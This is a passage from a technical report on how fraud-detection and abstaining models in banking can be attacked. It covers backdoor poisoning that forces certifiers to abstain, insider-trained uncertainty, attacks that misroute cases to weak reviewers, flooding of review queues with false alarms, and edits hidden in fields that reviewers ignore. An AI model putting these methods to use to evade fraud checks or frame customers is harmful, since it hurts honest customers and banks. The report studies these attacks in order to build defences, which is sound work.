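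Abstention also doesn't help when the altered record makes the model confidently wrong. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) attacked image classifiers that already had adversarial training. With three strong existing methods, the classifiers under attack could decide only 18% to 26% of images while keeping their error rate to 5%, because they were often as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. The researchers' own training method let classifiers decide more images. These tests counted wrong answers of every kind, so they don't measure the risk to honest customers specifically. Still, a bank shouldn't assume that a framed customer's score will fall in the uncertain range.

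### Attacks that force a model to abstain

In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) tried to make a model abstain as often as possible. They attacked the model's certifier, a program for proving that no small change to an input would alter the model's answer. If the proof fails, the model abstains and a slower fallback, such as a human reviewer, takes over.

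In one test, they added 1% extra images to a training set of handwritten digits. Each extra image had a small white square in the corner and a random label, so the model couldn't learn a stable answer for images with the square. With ordinary training, the share of such images that the certifier could approve fell from 88.3% to 15.6%. For images without the square it barely moved, from 87.5% to 86.6%, so a routine test would have looked fine. (The paper's abstract credits 1% poisoning with a fall of up to 95 percentage points, but that figure comes from an attacker who controlled the training process itself.)

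Existing defences did little. Two methods for detecting planted patterns found nothing, and removing three quarters of the least active units in one layer of the network raised the approval rate to only 38.0%. The experiments measured forced abstention on images. A similar attack on a shop, like the backdoors in tabular foundation models, would need a pattern that the shop's honest customers already share.

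Lorenz and colleagues express the average cost per case as

c_total = c_model + a × c_fallback,

where a is the share of cases on which the model abstains. If scoring a payment costs a tenth of a cent and a manual check costs $3, abstaining on 0.5% of payments brings the average to 1.6 cents. An attacker who raises that share to 5% brings it to 15.1 cents. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback has to be able to handle the system's full load, since an attacker can trigger it at will.

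The institution itself can also abuse abstention. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them, so it trains its model to be unsure about them. They tested this on loan data, targeting people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the records. For these applicants, the trained model assigned the right answer a probability of only about 60%, but its accuracy stayed at about 94%, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the change. This is one of the few direct tests of forced abstention on financial records, but the attacker is an insider with full control of the model. An outsider might get a similar result by corrupting labels, although Rabanser and colleagues expect that to be harder to control.

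One remedy is to compare the model's confidence with its actual accuracy. At the confidence level the attack aimed for, the two differed by 11 percentage points. A cryptographic protocol lets an outside auditor run the comparison without seeing the model, in about 0.42 seconds per loan record. The audit doesn't work if the auditor's test data contains too few of the targeted people. A gap also doesn't prove bad intent, since models can be badly calibrated by accident.

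Some systems choose among several models or experts instead of abstaining. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked the component that assigns each case. On Californian house-price data, the typical prediction error rose from 0.17 to 0.29 when the attack misdirected cases, and to 0.41 when it steered them to the weakest expert. A version trained to resist such attacks kept the error at 0.17 or 0.18. On photographs, when the attack steered cases to the weakest expert, accuracy was 64.8% with this defence and 13.4% without it. However, the defence lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 72.8% to 67.0%.

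The experts in these two tests were programs or simulations, and the researchers measured wrong answers but not waiting times. In a bank, a thief would want his case sent to the least careful reviewer, while someone framing a customer would want the customer's case sent to the slowest queue.

### How few wrongful abstentions are possible

There is also a mathematical limit on how well any abstaining model can do. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a setting in which a learner faces T cases in a row, and an adversary can insert any number of them. The learner is penalized for every wrong answer and for every abstention on a genuine case, but not for abstaining on an inserted case.

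Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, worked out the best possible results. They depend on d, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the learner's family of rules is. (It is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination.) If the learner knows what genuine cases look like, then for any β > 0 it can guarantee

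mistakes ≤ d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3),

with at most 2T/β wrongful abstentions on average. For a million cases, d = 10 and β = T, that means at most 480 mistakes and two wrongful abstentions.

The results are much worse if the learner doesn't know what genuine cases look like, as is usual for a bank. Mistakes then grow like T^α and wrongful abstentions like d × T^(1−α), where the learner chooses α. With the same million cases and α = ½, the learner makes on the order of 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 wrongful abstentions. With α = ⅔, it makes on the order of 10,000 mistakes and 1,000 wrongful abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can beat this trade-off by more than a constant factor, even if the adversary fixes its plan in advance.

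The guarantees also hold, up to constant factors, if the learner never sees the true answer after abstaining, as often happens with refused payments. They also rely on assumptions that make the bank's task easier, namely that every label the learner sees is true and that some rule in its family is always right. Abstaining on an inserted case is assumed to carry no penalty, but a framed customer's payment is genuine, with altered data, and someone bears the burden of delaying it.

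### Holding the payment or freezing the account

The UK lets payment providers delay suspicious payments, and Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, has a precautionary block. In 2025, Thailand moved towards freezing only the disputed sum. The choice of what to freeze matters in every country, but a bank has to take its time limits and release conditions from the current text of the rules that apply to it.

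Suppose a customer has $4,000 of her own and a stranger sends her $190. Freezing the account locks up all $4,190, including her rent money, while freezing only the disputed $190 leaves her own money available. The smaller freeze also removes most of an extortionist's leverage, since he can no longer threaten her access to her savings. In South Korea, where a report can suspend the whole account, much of this protection has to come afterwards, through the release procedure.

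Freezing only the disputed sum works less well against a real mule. He may have already forwarded the money, and the freeze wouldn't cover later payments from other victims. The bank could instead hold new deposits from strangers while letting salary and bill payments through. Like the simplified Korean review, that would help most employees but do less for small traders.

The bank also needs to decide what evidence ends a hold. Asking the customer to confirm the payment is quick and works well for an honest customer flagged because of manipulated data. But a thief who has taken over the account can also confirm it, and a customer being coached by a scammer over the phone may sincerely do so. The bank should at least seek confirmation through a phone number or device it had on record before the suspicious activity began.

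### A workflow with deadlines and defaults

The workflow below combines material from this report's sources and examples, and it has not been tested as a whole. Its time limits are illustrative, and any legal limit takes priority.

| Step | Time limit | If nobody acts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the format and treat a bad optional field as missing | 0.2 seconds, shared with step 2 | Refuse only what the bank cannot process | Experiments on format checks; the rest is a proposal |
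| 2. Score the payment with all attributes | As above | Approve it if the score is low | Routine practice |
| 3. Screen flagged payments for manipulation | One minute | Treat the payment as unmarked | Experiments, mostly outside finance |
| 4. Rescore marked payments without the suspicious records | One minute | Keep the first score | Proposal only |
| 5. If the second score is below the blocking threshold, hold that payment alone and contact the customer | Two hours for a purchase, one business day for a transfer | Let the second score decide, with a cap on the amount released | Experiments on abstention, mostly with images; the deadline and default are proposals |
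| 6. If many marks come from one feed, stop it from causing blocks | 24 hours | Restore the feed, but let it cause only holds | Proposal only |
| 7. Keep the payment, and others like it, out of training | 90 days | Leave them out and record the label as unknown | Experiments on removing bad records; the time limit is a proposal |

The framed customer's payment goes through step 4 with a fraud probability of 11%, so the bank holds it and contacts her. If she doesn't answer within two hours, the bank releases the payment, because 11% is below its review threshold. The mule's second score is 71%, so the bank blocks his payment without holding it first.

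A fixed default would be easier to explain to customers, but attackers could exploit it. If the bank always released a transfer when the customer didn't reply, a fraudster would wait for the deadline. If it always cancelled the transfer, a saboteur would succeed in blocking honest customers who missed the message. Using the second score to decide avoids both problems as long as the bank has correctly identified the suspicious records. If it hasn't, the cap limits the loss. The cap should apply to each customer's total for the day, or fraudsters will split a large transfer into small ones.

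The default in step 6 lets the feed cause only holds, because leaving it off indefinitely would help thieves and restoring it in full could start the false alarms again. With this limit, a framed customer waits two hours instead of losing her purchase.

During a large attack, reviewers could not reach every held payment before its deadline, so most would be released or cancelled by default. A bank therefore needs to test these defaults as carefully as it tests the model. It could start with held payments under $20 whose second score is close to the threshold, releasing a random half at the deadline and cancelling the rest. Later fraud reports on the released half would show how much fraud releasing by default lets through, and complaints about the cancelled half would give a rough idea of how many honest customers cancelling by default turns away.

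## Human review and how false alarms can overload it

A bank needs a default decision only for held payments that no reviewer reaches in time. The number of such payments depends on how many alerts arrive, and someone who can cause false alarms can increase the number of alerts.

### What a reviewer sees, decides and records

Wedge and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a model's score and expert-written rules are used together to pick out suspicious transactions, and analysts in a monitoring centre review the alerts around the clock. For the headphones purchase, an analyst might see the amount, the shop, the score, the columns that raised it most and the customer's recent payments. She can clear the payment, confirm it as fraud or contact the customer. Her decision may later become a training label.

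The review form should let a reviewer record suspected data manipulation, not just "fraud" or "not fraud". Suppose she notices that five strangers sent the customer small sums just before the alert. If she can only clear the payment, the bank counts the alert as an ordinary false alarm and can't tell how many others had the same cause. The form also needs an "unresolved" option so she doesn't have to guess when there is too little evidence.

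### A queue with room for 410 more alerts

Suppose the example bank has enough analysts for 7,000 reviews a day. At four minutes each, that is 467 hours of work, or about 58 people on eight-hour shifts. They can handle the usual 6,590 alerts, with room for 410 more. Then an attacker gets 5,000 honest payments flagged every day. The queue receives 11,590 alerts a day and the backlog grows by

11,590 − 7,000 = 4,590 a day.

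If the analysts pick cases at random, they review about 60% of them each day, including 966 of the 1,600 flagged frauds. That leaves 634 frauds and 3,956 honest payments unreviewed. If the bank approves unreviewed payments by default, it loses about $114,000 a day at $180 per fraud. If it refuses them, the 3,956 honest customers lose their purchases. Reviewing the remaining 4,590 cases at $3 each would cost $13,770 a day, far less than the fraud, but the bank would have to find trained analysts at short notice.

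The backlog also outlasts the attack. The analysts can handle only 410 extra reviews a day, so they need 11 days to clear the backlog from one day of flooding and 56 days to clear the backlog from five. They could keep up by spending 2.4 minutes on each alert instead of four, but they would presumably make more mistakes.

Experiments on deliberately flooding fraud reviewers with false alarms are hard to find. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) studies a similar problem in text. The attack alters a text so that a manipulation detector raises an alarm while the main classifier still gives the right answer. A moderator then sees a warning beside a correct classification and has reason to doubt both. Many such warnings would also add to the moderators' workload. The researchers tested an initial defence that uses the classifier's confidence and needs no retraining. A similar attack on a bank's manipulation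 screen would waste analysts' time without directly blocking anyone.

### Which alerts to review first

The table compares three ways of choosing the day's 7,000 reviews. Its numbers are invented, and no published experiment seems to have compared these methods during an attack.

| Order | Frauds not reviewed | Honest payments not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 634 | 3,956 |
| Highest score first, induced alerts at the bottom | 0 | 4,590 |
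| Highest score first, induced alerts at the top | 400 | 4,190 |
| Similar alerts grouped | 0 | 4,971, released after a sample check |

(The third row assumes that the 2,000 highest-scoring ordinary alerts include 1,200 frauds.)

Reviewing alerts in order of score works well for the bank if the attacker pushes each honest payment only just over the threshold, because analysts then finish all the ordinary alerts before they reach most of the induced ones. However, nearly all the honest customers flagged because of the attack then have to wait. Pushing their payments to the top of the queue would take more changes to each record.

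Analysts can review payments in order of expected loss, which is the probability of fraud multiplied by the amount. A $2,000 payment with a 15% chance of fraud has an expected loss of $300, so it is reviewed before a $180 payment with a 60% chance, whose expected loss is $108. This protects more of the bank's money, but it still leaves small, barely suspicious payments until last. An attacker who wants to waste analysts' time could also target businesses that make large payments.

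Both of these orders make most sense if the bank approves every payment it doesn't review. If it instead approves or refuses each unreviewed payment according to which has the lower average cost in the threshold rule, a review that always finds the truth saves that lower cost. For the headphones, the saving is about $21 at the threshold of 10.6% but only $2.36 at a fraud probability of 90%, because the bank would refuse the payment anyway and would usually be right. Reviews therefore save the most near the threshold, where the alerts that are easiest to induce also cluster.

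Analysts can group alerts because the attacker has to repeat himself. If all 5,000 alerts came from small deposits by the same set of senders, the analysts could treat them as one case and check a random sample of 29. If at least 10% of the group were fraudulent, the chance of finding no fraud in the sample would be less than 5%, so finding none would be fair evidence that the bank can release the rest. The analysts would then have 6,971 reviews left for the other 6,590 alerts, and the framed customers would get an answer the same day.

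Fraudsters could try to hide in such a group. If 200 frauds carried the same small deposits, they would make up 3.8% of the group, and a sample of 29 would miss them all about a third of the time. The bank would then release all 200, which at $180 each would total $36,000. Reviewing the group's largest payments individually would reduce the loss.

### Fields that reviewers don't check

An alert can mislead an analyst who looks at the wrong fields. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) presents attacks designed to exploit this weakness. The attacks favour changes to fields that matter to the model but that reviewers seldom look at. The attacker wants a bad loan application approved, so the results measure missed fraud.

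The attack software gives each field the weight

αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv].

Here h is 1 if reviewers check the field and 0 if they don't, v is the field's importance to the model from 0 to 1, and α and β set the balance between h and v. The software tries to keep the weighted changes small. If α and β are both 1, changing an important field has a weight of 0 if nobody checks it and 2 if reviewers do. Changing an unimportant field has a weight of 1 whether or not they check it.

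Cartella and colleagues tested this on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications, using an XGBoost model that correctly flagged 82 risky ones in the test data. They assumed that reviewers would check 10 of the 20 fields. The weights reduced the number of changes to checked fields by 64% with the boundary attack, from 592 to 214, but by only about 16% with the other two attacks. Every attack still succeeded on every application. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's current account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, below the threshold of 0.192.

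They also submitted 44 altered frauds to a fraud-detection system in commercial use. It gave 35 of them lower scores than the originals and accepted six without human review. The paper doesn't describe the system, so it is hard to say how far the result applies to others.

An attacker who wants a false alarm would often be wrong to hide the changes from the analyst. If the model flags a customer because of a field the analyst never looks at, the rest of the record looks ordinary and she may well clear it. The attacker would have a better chance of getting the block confirmed by changing something she does check, such as a link to a reported fraud, or of wasting her time by changing something slow to verify.

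Renard, Laugel and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense*, proposed telling the reviewer which fields to verify. Their method finds records that the model classifies the opposite way from the applicant's, then tests points between those records and the applicant's to find where the decision changes. It trains a small decision tree on points near that boundary and lists the fields the tree relies on most. Cartella and colleagues' attack favours fields that the model depends on and reviewers ignore, and those fields could appear high on the list.

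Renard and colleagues tried the method on 250 of the German loan applications and measured how closely the small tree matched the original model. In their one worked example, an applicant changed his age from 47 to 46 to get a loan. Age ranked third in importance (0.10), behind the loan amount (0.43) and credit history (0.28). They argue that age is the highest-ranked field that an applicant could easily falsify, though a reviewer working down the ranking would check two other fields first.

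The method should also help with false alarms. If a refusal depends mainly on "recent senders", the analyst knows to ask who those senders were. But neither study involved real reviewers. Cartella and colleagues guessed which fields people check, and Renard and colleagues called their work preliminary.

### Assigning each case to the model or to a reviewer

A bank can also choose who reviews each alert. In a method called learning to defer, software estimates how likely the model and each reviewer are to get a case right, then assigns the case to one of them. In practice, the method needs to limit each reviewer's caseload, because a simple version would send everything to the best reviewer and soon overload her.

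Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each have time for one alert. Ana would be right about alert A 95% of the time and alert B 90% of the time. Ben would be right about A 90% of the time and B 60% of the time. Software that assigns the alerts in order gives A to Ana, who is more accurate on it, and leaves B for Ben, for an average of 1.55 correct decisions. Software that considers both alerts together would give A to Ben and B to Ana, for an average of 1.80.

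*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) provides a public dataset for testing such methods. It is built from a million synthetic applications to open a bank account, modelled on real ones. Large records of real reviewers' decisions are not publicly available, so the dataset includes 50 simulated fraud analysts whose chance of error depends on the details of the application. Some rely heavily on the model's score, some use few fields, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older applicants.

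The study tested three ways of assigning cases in 300 scenarios with different workloads, teams and absences. The baseline method automatically declines the 5% of applications with the highest scores, assigns the next highest to analysts at random until their time runs out, and accepts the rest. The other two methods predict each analyst's errors and assign cases either one at a time or as a whole batch. The table shows the total cost of mistakes, where a missed fraud costs about 19 times as much as a false alarm. Using the model alone, the total cost was 918.

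| Simulated team | Random assignment | One case at a time | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 746–768 | 773–790 | 765–789 |
| Standard | 731–742 | 757–782 | 773–788 |
| Uses few fields | 752–766 | 738–770 | 737–755 |
| Follows the model | 813–816 | 873–905 | 783–810 |
| Unfair to older applicants | 712–736 | 708–726 | 682–714 |

Predicting the analysts' errors didn't help with the mixed team. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds for a model to learn which analysts would miss them. Predictions worked better for teams with simpler habits.

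The team with the lowest total cost was also the unfair one. With whole-batch assignment, one age group's false positive rate was about four times the other's. The cost measure counts all false alarms equally, whichever group they affect, so a bank that tracked only total cost would have chosen this team.

In a follow-up, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, developed a method called DeCCaF. It learns from past alerts that only one analyst reviewed, as is normal in a bank, and chooses assignments that

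maximise Σ_i Σ_a P(correct | x_i, a) × A_ia.

A_ia is 1 if alert i goes to decision-maker a (the model or an analyst) and 0 otherwise. Each alert goes to exactly one decision-maker, and each analyst gets a set number of alerts. (The published formula has "minimise", but it is clear from the text that this is a slip.) The method gives costlier mistakes more weight in training.

DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% in tests with teams of nine simulated analysts. Each analyst and the model had to take roughly a tenth of the cases, so the tests don't show what would happen if alerts suddenly rose by 76%, as in the flooding example. The analysts would have no more time, so the model or a default would have to decide the extra cases.

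This makes it safer for a bank to train the model and the assignment software separately. Some methods train them together and let the model be weak on cases that usually go to people. Alves and colleagues warn that such a system would perform badly if fewer people were available. A flood of false alarms has the same effect, because it forces the model to decide cases that people would usually handle.

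Collecting reviewers' answers for training also takes time away from the live queue. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that good deferral systems can be trained with substantially fewer of those answers, which saves work before launch but doesn't shorten the queue afterwards.

### Attacks on the assignment software

Montreuil and colleagues, whose attack steered photographs to the weakest expert, also tested an attack that didn't target any particular expert. It cut accuracy to 17.2%, or to 49.8% with their defence. They suggest that an attacker might send extra work to a partner and share the fees, a motive that could apply to outside reviewers paid per case.

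*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the attacks to systems that train the model and assignment software together. For each case, such a system scores every possible answer and every reviewer, so two answers and nine reviewers produce 11 scores. If a reviewer has the highest score, the case goes to her; otherwise the model decides it. An attacker can alter the record until the score he wants is the highest. This lets him force unnecessary reviews, which could be enough to fill a queue.

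Their formula adds a fixed penalty for consulting a reviewer, and another if the reviewer is wrong. The consultation penalty is the same whether the reviewer has two cases waiting or 2,000, so the system would keep sending cases during a flood of alerts. Capacity limits like DeCCaF's would prevent that, but alerts triggered by manipulated data could still take up review slots that other customers needed. The researchers report that their defences improved resistance in tests on images and tabular data. They measured the quality of decisions, so the effect on queues is untested.

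### How often reviewers are right

Measurements of real fraud analysts are scarce. Wedge and colleagues wrote in 2017 that adding human review to a model could reduce the false positive rate by 5% but would require a lot of labour. They didn't say whether they meant 5% of the rate or five percentage points. They also cited a 2015 estimate that only one in five flagged transactions was fraudulent, a slightly lower share than in the running example.

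In one of DeCCaF's test scenarios, simulated analysts caught 83% of the frauds but wrongly rejected 28% of the honest applicants. Fraud made up 11.3% of the applications they reviewed. At that rate of wrongful rejection, about 1,400 of the 5,000 framed customers would still be blocked after a full review. The researchers chose these error rates to make the tests realistic and did not measure them on people.

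Seeing the model's score can affect a reviewer's judgement, more for some people than for others. FiFAR's design draws on earlier studies in which people corrected some of a model's mistakes, and others in which seeing a score changed how well experts performed.

FiFAR gives a rough idea of how much deference to the model could weaken human review. Its standard team and the team that follows the model have similar overall error rates. But when cases were assigned at random, the standard team reduced the cost of mistakes by about 180 compared with the model alone, while the team that follows the model reduced it by only about 100. Review helps less when it repeats the model's errors. The problem is worse for a framed customer, because the attacker has distorted the score that these reviewers follow.

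As a simple precaution, the bank could have analysts record a first decision before they see the score. It could also add unmarked cases with known answers to the queue and check whether accuracy falls during a flood of alerts. If 70 of the 7,000 daily reviews were test cases, the bank would use 1% of its review capacity to find out how reliable the rest were.

### Choosing which payments to label

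Reviewers normally label only what the model flags, so their records contain little information about the fraud it approves. Yeh, Lee and Pan, in *Threat Domain Partitioning and Sorted Rejection Labeling*, accept this limit in exchange for cheaper labels. In their method for selfie and identity checks, people label the highest-scoring cases first and stop when the number of honest people wrongly rejected reaches a target share of all cases. With a target of 0.1% and a million payments, they would stop at the 1,000th honest payment and set the threshold at its score.

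They expect this measure to stay stable because honest users, unlike fraudsters, don't adapt to the model. But an attacker who makes honest users look fraudulent breaks that assumption. If he pushes 1,000 honest payments into the top scores, the labelling stops much earlier and the threshold ends up too high. The bank would then approve more fraud, even though the method had met its target.

To estimate both false alarms and missed frauds, a bank has to sample approved payments as well as flagged ones. A plain random sample takes a lot of work. The example bank misses 400 frauds among 993,410 approved payments, so analysts would have to check about 2,500 to find one. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold would probably find more. If the bank reviewed one in ten payments there and one in 1,000 elsewhere, it would estimate the total by counting each fraud found near the threshold as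 ten and each fraud found elsewhere as 1,000.

In theory, reviewing a sample of all payments removes the bias that comes from reviewing only flagged ones, as long as every payment has some chance of selection and the reviewers are right. Sampling can't correct the bias of a reviewer who follows the model's score, so reviewers should not be able to tell whether the model approved or flagged a case. Studies measuring how much this sampling improves fraud labels during an attack are hard to find.

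### Legal rights to human review

European law gives some customers a right to human review, though not for every declined payment. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

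A frozen bank account is more likely to count as a significant effect than a single refused $180 purchase. The article also protects only individuals, so a headphone shop run as a company couldn't rely on it if a card processor flagged all its sales.

The reviewer must have real influence over the outcome. EU data protection regulators say that a token human step doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Having an analyst confirm whatever the model flags may therefore not be enough. An organisation normally has one month to respond to a request under the regulation, and can take two more if requests are complex or numerous. A flood of false alarms could produce numerous requests, which could leave honest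 customers without an account for three months.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud. Once the high-risk rules apply, credit-scoring systems will need oversight by people who understand the danger of relying too much on a machine's output. A fraud model will not have to meet that requirement under the credit-scoring entry, even if its mistakes lock a customer out of her account.
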